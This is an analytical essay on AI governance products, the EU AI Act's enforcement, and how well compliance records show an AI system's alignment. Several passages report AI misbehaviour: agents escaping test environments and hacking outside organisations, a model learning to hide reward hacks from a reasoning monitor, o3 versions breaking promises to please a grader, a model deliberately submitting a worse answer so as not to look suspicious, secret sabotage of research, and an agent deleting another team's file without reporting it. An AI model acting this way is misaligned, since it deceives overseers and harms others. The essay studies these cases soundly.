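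The AI products in Shinners's guide give some idea of what he meant. The vendor Saidot's platform automatically classifies an AI system under the Act when a customer registers it, so software gives the first answer to whether the system is high-risk, which can be a difficult legal question. Modulos's own product estimates each risk in euros, pounds or dollars. If a company thinks there is a 1% chance of an incident that would cost it €2 million, the expected loss is €20,000. But if the true chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss is anywhere from €2,000 to €200,000. Showing only the €20,000 figure on a dashboard makes the estimate look far more certain than it is, and for a risk like loss of control, even the full range would understate the uncertainty.

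Ari Waldman, also a law professor, studied the closest precedent, the privacy industry. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at vendors, attended product demonstrations and webinars, and read the industry's literature. He concluded that training sessions, audits and paper trails were taking the place of actual privacy protection. In *Outsourcing Privacy* (2021), he argued that many vendors built their own interpretations of privacy law into their products. They favoured requirements that could be turned into code, so a customer who relied on the product could overlook the others.

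This is good evidence about what vendors built and how companies used it. It is weaker evidence for the final step, that regulators accept the vendors' interpretation, because interviews and demonstrations can't measure how often that happens. Edelman's research did measure deference, but it was judges' deference to structures that employers had mostly set up without software.

OneTrust began in the privacy software industry that Waldman studied and now sells AI governance as well. Truyo also started in privacy. It builds a list of a customer's AI from scans and surveys, and since July 2026 has offered a warranty of up to $1 million on compliance. Shinners recommends these two companies to buyers who want a "privacy programme extending into AI". Privacy and AI law both call for assessments, records and named responsibilities, so a vendor can reuse much of its product. Waldman's findings therefore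 have some relevance to AI, but nobody seems to have repeated his study with AI governance vendors.

A vendor can also save its customers work by using the same check for several laws. Modulos says that 453 of its 929 controls serve two or more legal or technical frameworks. Reusing a check is probably harmless for an inventory or an access rule, but it gives a vendor some reason to concentrate on requirements the laws share, such as paperwork.

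Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and Shinners calls runtime guardrails "direct evidence" of this. He has a point, because the article applies to the whole system and a guardrail may be part of it. But having a guardrail doesn't show that it works well, and the filter that Choi and colleagues tested blocked many legitimate requests. If enough buyers, consultants and auditors repeat Shinners's claim, an inspector in 2028 may accept a system as robust just because it has a guardrail.

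### Influence is plausible but not shown

There seems to be no public evidence that governance vendors shaped the AI Act's treatment of alignment, and the dates make it less likely. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, months before IBM described Alignment Studio or Luminos described its "AI alignment platform". Forrester's business definition is slightly older, but recital 110 doesn't resemble it and doesn't mention organisational values, as it presumably would if vendors had rewritten it.

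The governance vendors Holistic AI, founded in 2018, and Credo AI, founded in 2020, existed while the EU was drafting the Act, so they had time to lobby for documentation duties that would help their sales. But there seems to be no public consultation response that connects a governance vendor to particular wording in the Act, the code or EN 18286. Much of the influence clearly runs from regulation to the vendors. Gartner says regulation drives demand for their products, and Modulos updated its buyer's guide when the Official Journal published the reference to EN 18286.

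According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the AI standards with experts from industry, society and academia. Modulos says its experts serve on the committee, so at least one vendor helps write standards that its customers will pay it to help them follow.

Modulos's seat gave its experts access to the drafting, but outsiders can't tell whether they influenced the text without knowing what they proposed and what the others accepted. They may well have been useful, since people who build quality management software know which requirements a small company can't meet. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has looked into the drafting of the AI standards after a complaint that it was unbalanced, and asked the Commission how transparent and inclusive the drafting was. The Commission replied that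 it reviews each standard before publishing the reference that gives it legal effect.

This arrangement partly resembles the one Edelman's theory describes, but it is official. In her cases, judges gradually came to accept structures that employers had invented. Under EU law, following a suitable standard counts as compliance, and the experts who write the standard include industry's own. The Commission's review is a real safeguard, but the standard's legal effect makes the committee's membership matter more than it would in a purely advisory body.

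The developers of the largest models may be better placed than any vendor to shape the legal meaning of alignment. Under the code of practice, each developer writes its own safety framework, including its risk levels and its criteria for acceptable risk, and must justify both. The AI Office could reject a weak justification, but over several years it could also get used to whatever the developers submit.

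That partly depends on whether the regulators have enough people to look beyond the documents. The code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that the whole office was adding 38. The office's outside advisers, however, don't come from the governance industry. According to the European Commission, most members of the Act's scientific panel work in academia, and the rest work in independent research, civil society and bodies linked to the public sector. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies lost control of models, so its members are unlikely to confuse policy compliance with alignment.

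The vendors' interpretation is more likely to take hold among the national authorities that will supervise high-risk systems. The first proper test will be their decisions after December 2027, which will show whether they check how a guardrail performed or only whether the company had one.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big dispute under the Act concerns the developers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments. OpenAI's hacked one other organisation and Anthropic's hacked three. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. They could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It can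 fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had made the inquiry public in October. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The office asks developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

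The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. These agents did reach the real world, but their developers hadn't meant to test them there, so a lawyer could argue that this was a laboratory accident rather than real-world testing. The exemption looks much weaker if the model was already on the market when the test took place.

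*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts disagree about how far the Commission's powers reach. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, centered on when a product reaches the market, and sees no clear consensus on models still in testing. The Commission says that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the hacking incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would make the companies responsible for their precautions rather than for the hacking itself.

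The Commission's argument fits the Act's purpose better. A model that can break into other companies is dangerous before anyone buys it, and a duty to prevent loss of control would be odd if it began only when the model was sold. Recital 110 says that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the code, in which signatories accept that they should manage risks during development, including before release. But a recital can't override an exemption in an article, and a voluntary code can't extend the law, so the companies could still win the case even if the Commission is right about the Act's purpose.

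The Commission has already treated at least one testing incident as reportable. Soares writes that it acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a report the Act required after the company's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software.

Even a win for the Commission might not achieve much. The AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which are remedies suited to a faulty product. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can say it has shut the model down and is using another. If the fault comes from how the developer trains and tests its models, the next model may well have the same fault. Pandit suggests that regulators could require other precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has solved the problem.

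These agents were running inside the companies that built them, and no customer's governance product was involved. A company can list only the agents it knows about, and its guardrails check only the systems it runs. An organisation the agents broke into could have scored full marks on all 13 of Gartner's capabilities and still not had the intruding agent in its inventory. Good ordinary security might have kept the agent out, but only the developer could have retrained the model or built a better test environment.

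## What a clean compliance record would miss at Google and Anthropic

A customer's compliance record can't show how training changed a model, but developers and outside researchers can study that. Two documents from October 2026 illustrate why this matters. In one, Google described a training mistake that taught a model to keep quiet about its cheating. In the other, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

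### A penalty in the wrong place

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is a good place to look for reward hacking, such as a coding agent rewriting a test instead of fixing the program. In *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers had one language model monitor another for reward hacking. The monitor did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

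*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to this written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| What Google measured | Change over the run |
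|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are changes relative to the start of the run. The third figure is a share of the hacks, not of all the model's answers, so the model didn't necessarily cheat on a third of its tasks.

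Suppose the model committed 100 hacks in a batch of tasks at the start, and the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects a 26% rise in hacks. The numbers would then look like this:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| **All hacks** | **100** | **126** |

On these assumptions, the hacks the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while the hacks it didn't mention quadrupled. Most of the 61% fall would then have to come from the model using fewer telltale words per hack, perhaps by briefly mentioning a trick it used to discuss at length.

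Google's measure of the solutions themselves suggests that cheating rose, so the 61% is unlikely to be a fall in openly discussed hacks. Such a fall would have cut the 89 open hacks to about 35. If those made up 63.6% of the total, the total would be about 54, and Google's mistake would have nearly halved the cheating.

The model could avoid the penalty by giving up a shortcut, which might lose it points on the task, or by leaving out a sentence, which had no drawback. When Google hid the model's thoughts in a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably did cause them to fall in the first run. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a model that Google sells, but Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

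A governance product could easily recreate the problem. Microsoft's guardrails check messages, tool calls and replies, not reasoning. But suppose the broadband company buys a tool that scans its chatbot's reasoning for phrases such as "without telling the customer". The alarms may be very useful if the company only has people read them. If it also trains the chatbot to set off fewer alarms, it repeats Google's mistake on purpose. Its dashboard could show 61% fewer alarms while the chatbot behaved somewhat worse.

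Anthropic has this problem too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post on a report that Anthropic published in August 2026, Mowshowitz lists grading pressure on its models' reasoning among the company's disclosures. Developers can also miss a weakness because nobody has built the test for it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its reasoning shows, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

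### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. Some concern what the models can do. For example, Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. Others concern what the models are like, and several concern the safeguards that would limit the damage if the other claims were wrong.

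Anthropic claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad models, a review of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment of the finished models. It says two of these make such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" and the other two make it "unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

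Suppose someone initially puts the chance of such misalignment at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the four lines of evidence are independent and each cuts the odds to a third, the odds fall to 1 to 324, or about 0.3%. But if a model could make all four unreliable by recognising tests, together they might be worth little more than one. The odds would then be about 1 to 12, or 8%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

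In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of the safeguards or alignment training. METR found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

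A model that can't do much harm is safe for now, whatever it is trying to do. This reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable, but a compliance record wouldn't show this, because a model unwilling to cause a catastrophe and one unable to would have the same clean log.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, judging its argument without running experiments on the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

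METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March about an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought some of the supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments. METR relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. A compliance record provides this kind of evidence, which is decent evidence against frequent, visible harm. METR combined it with its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, results from unreleased tests, and private material from Anthropic.

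Researchers also want to know why a model did something bad. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog explains that a model which didn't notice a harm needs different safeguards from one which noticed and went ahead. To tell them apart, Anthropic's researchers look at what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They treat the written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect how the model made its decision. Their findings include transcripts in which models secretly sabotaged AI research they objected to.

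Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A policy log might record this as one permitted deletion. A researcher would need to check whether the agent had seen that the file was in use and whether it could have deleted something else, then run the test again with a more prominent warning.

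METR's doubts about detection call for one more kind of evidence, a demonstration that a method catches a bad model when one exists. Researchers can get this evidence by building a model with a known fault and checking whether the method finds it. The table compares these kinds of evidence with what a governance product would normally hold.

| Question | What researchers can use | What a governance product normally records |
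|---|---|---|
| Could the model do serious harm without getting caught? | Tests of its abilities, including covert ones | Its permissions, and any limits on its actions |
| Did training teach it something bad? | Records of the training, and experiments with deliberately bad training | The name and version of the model |
| Why did it take a bad action? | Its apparent beliefs, its alternatives, its reasoning and similar runs | The action, some context and the verdict |
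| Does it behave differently when it expects a check? | Tests that change its beliefs about who is checking | Its conduct under the company's own checks |
| Would the method catch a bad model? | Trials on models with known faults | Usually tests of whether the check catches forbidden outputs |

Even a complete record of what happened may not show what a model was trying to do. After Anthropic's agents got out of test environments, the company told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration had caused the incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later walked the letter back.

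### Two copies of the same model

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) comes close to testing what a model does to satisfy its checker. The researchers, mostly from the evaluation group Apollo Research and from OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or what it predicted its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, would reward. A model doing either behaves the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

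To separate what the grader rewards from what the developers want, the researchers trained two copies of the same version of o3, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

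| How often the model broke its promise | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| When it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| When it believed the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| **Difference** | **16 points** | **78 points** |

The belief that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the earlier version's odds of breaking its promise but multiplied the later version's odds by almost 70.

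Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have taken much less work. But a model might not believe the statement, or might recognise it as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want to see. In one of the researchers' examples, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

They gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because of a problem in early experiments. When they changed the model's beliefs about only one of the two, the model used those beliefs to infer the other's views. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that an invented EU law required a certain code style. It inferred that the leadership must agree with the law and adopted the style.

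Højmark and colleagues then checked their method in the way METR's objection calls for. They trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. When they applied it to a model that someone else had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

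The trend in o3 also appeared in tests of morally neutral choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The 87% doesn't apply to the o3 that OpenAI sold, because these versions had no safety training. The later version also broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. The 9% is more revealing, because the same model became mostly honest once it believed that its grader wanted honesty. The researchers can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one side, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

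Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader, so a guardrail counts as one too. A company that checks its agent for honesty might therefore get honest behaviour only while the agent expects the check, and its records would still look excellent. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which someone who saw only the score would have found nothing odd. A Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

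Sometimes the reasoning doesn't reveal this either. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Anthropic found these signs by monitoring the model's internal activity, which a company renting the model can't do.

### What 10,000 clean runs can show

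If a sample of 10,000 conversations contains no violations, the agent's true violation rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the limit after *n* trials without a violation is about 3/*n*.

"95% confidence" means that if the true violation rate were 0.03% or higher, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model is safe. At a rate of 0.03%, a company with a million conversations a month could still have 300 violations a month. To show with the same confidence that violations happen less than once in a million conversations, it would need about 3 million clean ones.

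The trials also have to be independent, and repeated tests often aren't. Suppose the 10,000 trials are 100 scripted scenarios run 100 times each, and the agent does nearly the same thing in every run of a scenario. The company then has something closer to 100 trials, and the limit rises to about 3%.

The test with the deleted file comes from a tracker that the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. According to Faisal, the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Those rates would match 2 and 157 cheats in 250 runs. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, but Astra's rate would rest on just two cheats. Even if all 250 runs were independent, its true rate on such tasks could be as high as 2.5%.

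A record also has to cover the right runs. When Anthropic looked for cases of its agents getting into outside systems, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad.

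More trials of the same kind don't help with situations that the trials leave out. Let *q* be the share of an agent's work that differs in some important way from anything in the record, perhaps because the agent can tell that nobody is checking. If *p* is its rate of violations in familiar situations and *u* its rate in the others, then

*overall rate* = (1 − *q*)*p* + *qu*

The clean record limits *p* to about 0.03%, but *u* could be anything from 0 to 100%. If 1% of the work is unfamiliar, the overall rate could be as high as 1.03%, more than 30 times the limit for familiar work. Another million clean trials on familiar work would bring the limit on *p* close to zero but would not change the limit on *qu*.

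Finally, a record contains only detected violations. If a check catches a fixed share of violations, the company has to divide the limit by that share. A check that depended on a model mentioning its hacks would have caught about 89% of them at the start of Google's run and 64% at the end, so the corrected limit would rise from 0.034% to 0.047%. The correction is small, but the company can make it only if it knows the share, and Google's training changed the share unintentionally.

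A clean compliance record is not evidence against hidden goals if an agent with such goals is as likely to produce it as a well-meaning agent. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent behaves well only when it expects a check. If that kind of agent and a well-meaning one would each produce a clean record 99% of the time, the company should still put the chance at 10% after seeing a clean record. It needs a test on which the two would probably behave differently. If a well-meaning agent would pass such a test 90% of the time and the other kind 10%, a pass would lower the chance to about 1%.

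### What a deployer can reasonably do

A governance vendor could reply that hardly any of its customers can do this kind of research. An insurer can't get half-trained versions of o3 and has no reason to invent thousands of documents about OpenAI's leadership. METR, which has investigated more thoroughly than any insurer could, thinks the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But customers do get wrong answers, and employees do paste personal data into chatbots. Policy checks catch a lot of that, so the vendor could argue that a company with a limited budget should buy them.

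Most of this reply is right. For a company deciding what to do now, a filter that stops its chatbot from revealing account numbers is probably more useful than worrying about hidden goals. The reply is also right that the research is a job for developers and the people who evaluate them.

But METR's verdict is too narrow to support the reply. It covers only catastrophic risk, and an agent that is nowhere near causing a catastrophe can still cost its owner a lot of money. It also covers only particular models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again found that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If the risk is judged low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, it needs to be reassessed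 for every new model, and customers often get a new model simply because their supplier has upgraded.

The claim that most present harms are ordinary failures is probably true, since wrong answers are common and calculated deception seems to be much rarer. But it is hard to assess, because companies mostly count the harms that their checks catch. The agent that deleted another team's file wouldn't appear in such a count unless the other team complained and somebody traced the loss.

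A deployer can also use public tests to choose its model, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is wide enough to be useful despite the small samples. Cawley (2026) covers the Gray Swan results for TechRadar in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The quotation in that headline is a fair argument for looking at the results, because cheating on small tasks may be a warning about large ones. Good behavior on small tasks is weaker evidence, because a model might still cheat when there is more to gain.

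A deployer can also run a crude version of the experiment with two copies. The shop with the refund agent could write 500 test conversations in which the customer isn't owed a refund and run each one twice, once with a note that a manager will read the transcript and once without. If the agent pays 10% of the customers with the note and 40% without it, the shop has found a difference that its policy log would never have shown, since every refund was within the limit. If there is no difference, the shop has learned much less, because a capable model might recognise both versions as tests.

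For the rest, a deployer has to rely on what developers and evaluators tell it. It can ask whether the developer penalised the model's written reasoning in training, and whether anyone has tried the developer's tests on a model with a known fault, but it may not see the evidence behind the answers. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than for its review of the misalignment claims, and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

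## When the policy itself is in dispute

A system can obey its policy perfectly, with no hidden goals, and still do something that many people would object to. Obeying the Chinese law on core socialist values would be an example. Achintalwar and colleagues list that law alongside a company's style guide in their paper on IBM's Alignment Studio, and they call all the examples on the list "valid desired behaviors depending on the context". They write in a footnote about their own values that "we should not impose them on end-communities".

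The footnote is modest, but it leaves out who made the rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China, a state regulator, issued it in 2023, and the people who use chatbots there had little say in it. Even if IBM's researchers decline to impose their values on those people, the regulator still imposes its own, and a tool like Alignment Studio would help it do so. This hardly matters for a style guide, but suppose a company trains a chatbot on the Chinese rule and a student asks it what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. A refusal follows the policy, and an honest answer is a violation that the company's testers would try to eliminate. Better training and guardrails would leave the student worse off, because they would make an honest answer less likely.

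### A censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann (2026) make a general argument out of such cases in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. They start from the premise that alignment methods work for any purpose. The training that teaches a model to refuse bomb-making instructions can also teach it to refuse questions about history, so whoever chooses the values decides whether the method protects people or censors them. The premise is hard to dispute, since IBM's researchers designed Alignment Studio to work from almost any written policy.

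Ball and Hackemann's next premise is that some of the governments and large-model developers that control these methods have reasons to misuse them, and already do. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision, so not every unwelcome rule qualifies. They give examples from each stage at which somebody can control a model.

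| Stage | What it takes | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining data | Very high computing power and high expertise | Chinese companies remove "problematic" text with the help of keyword lists |
| Training after that | Moderate to high computing power and expertise | China's regulator reportedly requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
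| Controls while the model runs | Little computing power, low to moderate expertise | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. Changes to the system message of Elon Musk's Grok moved its answers towards his views |

The guardrails that governance vendors sell apply at the cheapest stage. Ball and Hackemann mostly leave out deployers because deployers reach fewer people, but any company with a guardrail product can stop its chatbot from discussing a subject the company finds awkward.

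Ball and Hackemann also argue that misuse is becoming more harmful. In a survey of six countries, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. A handful of companies supply most of the models, and by one measure the world's average level of liberal democracy has fallen back to its 1985 level. They conclude that researchers who improve alignment methods are also improving a censor's tools, and should plan for that. They ask for better tests of political bias and suppressed information, access for auditors, and competition between developers.

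There is good evidence that censorship is happening, but much weaker evidence that alignment research has made it more effective. Keyword lists are old, and anyone can write a system message, so a determined government would have used both without that research. The best evidence that the research matters may be the failure of a simpler method with Grok. When its instructions included being more "politically incorrect", it also praised Hitler, which drew wide attention. A more precise method might have changed its politics unnoticed.

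Ball and Hackemann consider objections from people more alarmed than they are and from people less alarmed. The more alarmed might want to stop alignment research altogether, and might value jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as insurance against censorship. Ball and Hackemann reply that poorly aligned chatbots have already been linked to suicides, that criminals would benefit from models without safeguards, and that alignment will matter more as AI acts with less supervision. The less alarmed might answer that courts and constitutions protect people in democracies. Ball and Hackemann agree up to a point, but say this protection depends on a state that is willing and able to enforce its laws, and that in the United States the First Amendment may even protect a company that slants its own model.

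The less alarmed critic can also point out that a government could simply ban the models it dislikes, as China has done. Ball and Hackemann don't address this objection. A decent answer is that people who can't open a website know something is missing, but they may not notice when a fluent reply is slanted.

In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel go further and call all alignment censorship, which they define as any intentional suppression of content by states and corporations. Under that definition, even a filter that hides customers' account numbers is censorship. They accept that censorship isn't always objectionable, so the label doesn't settle which rules are bad. In one of their examples, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures in the months before the 2024 American election. The company may have had the reasonable aim of not sending people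 to the wrong polling place, but a first-time voter who needed help didn't get it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Chinese state forbids things a user might want, whereas in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon), the developer forbade uses the state wanted. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

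Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. It refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts.

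| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the law covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| What counts as interference | Sabotage, malicious additions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Much the same, but with "manipulate" in place of "subvert" |
| Why the court thought the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
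| Result | The designation was unlawful | The exclusion was lawful |

The difference between the laws explains part of the disagreement, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Nobody disputed that Anthropic can't access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

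The D.C. Circuit split two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on what Anthropic does before it delivers a model. He wrote that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute about whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. The restrictions and the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed, so the majority treated the developer's influence over its own model as a security risk.

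*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant people who sabotage systems by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product.

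Katsas counted Anthropic's training of Claude on a written constitution among the company's restrictions. So the better Anthropic gets at giving Claude the values it intends, the greater the risk Claude may pose to a customer who wants different ones. Christiano defines alignment with respect to a particular operator, and here both the developer and the customer had a claim to be that operator.

The Pentagon has some reason to worry. It tests each model before using it, but a good result can't show how Claude would respond to an order that nobody has tried. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the same is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black boxes. Anthropic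 differed from other developers because it refused the contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The appeals ruling stands in the meantime, so the California victory hasn't reopened the Pentagon's supply chain to Claude. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

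### Whose policy?

Suppose a Pentagon analyst asks an AI agent to combine purchased location records on Americans with their public posts. The department's lawyers believe existing law allows this, and its policy permits it, but the developer's terms forbid it. If the agent does the work, it complies with the department's policy and violates the developer's terms, so calling it "compliant" means very little without specifying which rules it followed.

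Whose policy an AI system is checked against usually depends on who runs the checks. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its own usage terms through software, so the Pentagon would hold the log and could score it against Pentagon rules. A company that buys a governance product is in the same position as the Pentagon. Its compliance record shows how well the system followed the rules the company loaded, and shows a breach of the developer's terms only if the company chose to check for one.

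Applying the strictest rule, as Virtue AI's PolicyGuard does by default, would let the developer block anything it dislikes. Disputed requests could go to a person instead, but somebody has to choose that person. According to a Pentagon official, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. A bank might let its own manager grant exceptions, but an army understandably wouldn't leave that decision to a supplier.

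Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, makes the customer's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of essential software reserving control over lawful military uses. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls this "reverse regulation", in which private firms set the terms on which public institutions may use an important technology. Such terms are legal and common, but they are a poor way to settle basic questions about privacy and national security, because Anthropic's executives are not elected and another supplier can offer looser terms.

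That is a good argument for having legislators decide, but a weaker one for letting the customer decide in the meantime, because the people under surveillance aren't the customer either. It also doesn't justify punishing a supplier for refusing. Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

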